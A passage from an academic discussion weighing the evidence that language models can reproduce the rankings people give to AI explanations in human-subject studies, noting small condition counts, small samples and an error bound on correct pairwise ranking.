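These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the teaching, reliance and model-improvement studies each compared only three conditions. Three conditions can be ranked in six ways, and three of those rankings have a correlation of at least 0.5 with the human order, so a random ranking would reach 0.5 half the time. The positive correlations for all 14 models in the reliance study are better evidence, although models trained on similar text may share biases.

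The human rankings are also uncertain. The reliance test used Chen and colleagues' income task, which had 13 participants, and reproducing the ranking with a language model can't make that result more reliable. Kenny and colleagues left the biography task out of their main results because the language models did so well without help that explanations could improve their answers only slightly.

Language models can sometimes rank explanations correctly even when their scores are wrong. Let μ_i be the average human score with explanation i, and ε_i the language model's error in estimating it. The order of two explanations is sure to be right if

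|ε_i − ε_j| < |μ_i − μ_j|

In the teaching study, people scored 63.6% with counterfactuals and 61.4% with causal explanations. The language model is guaranteed to rank these two correctly only if its errors on the two scores differ by less than 2.2 percentage points. Large differences are easier to reproduce, but they are also easier to detect with a small human study.

Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models alongside human studies, for example to choose which explanations to test on people. Running a language model more times makes its ranking more stable but doesn't show whether people would agree with it.
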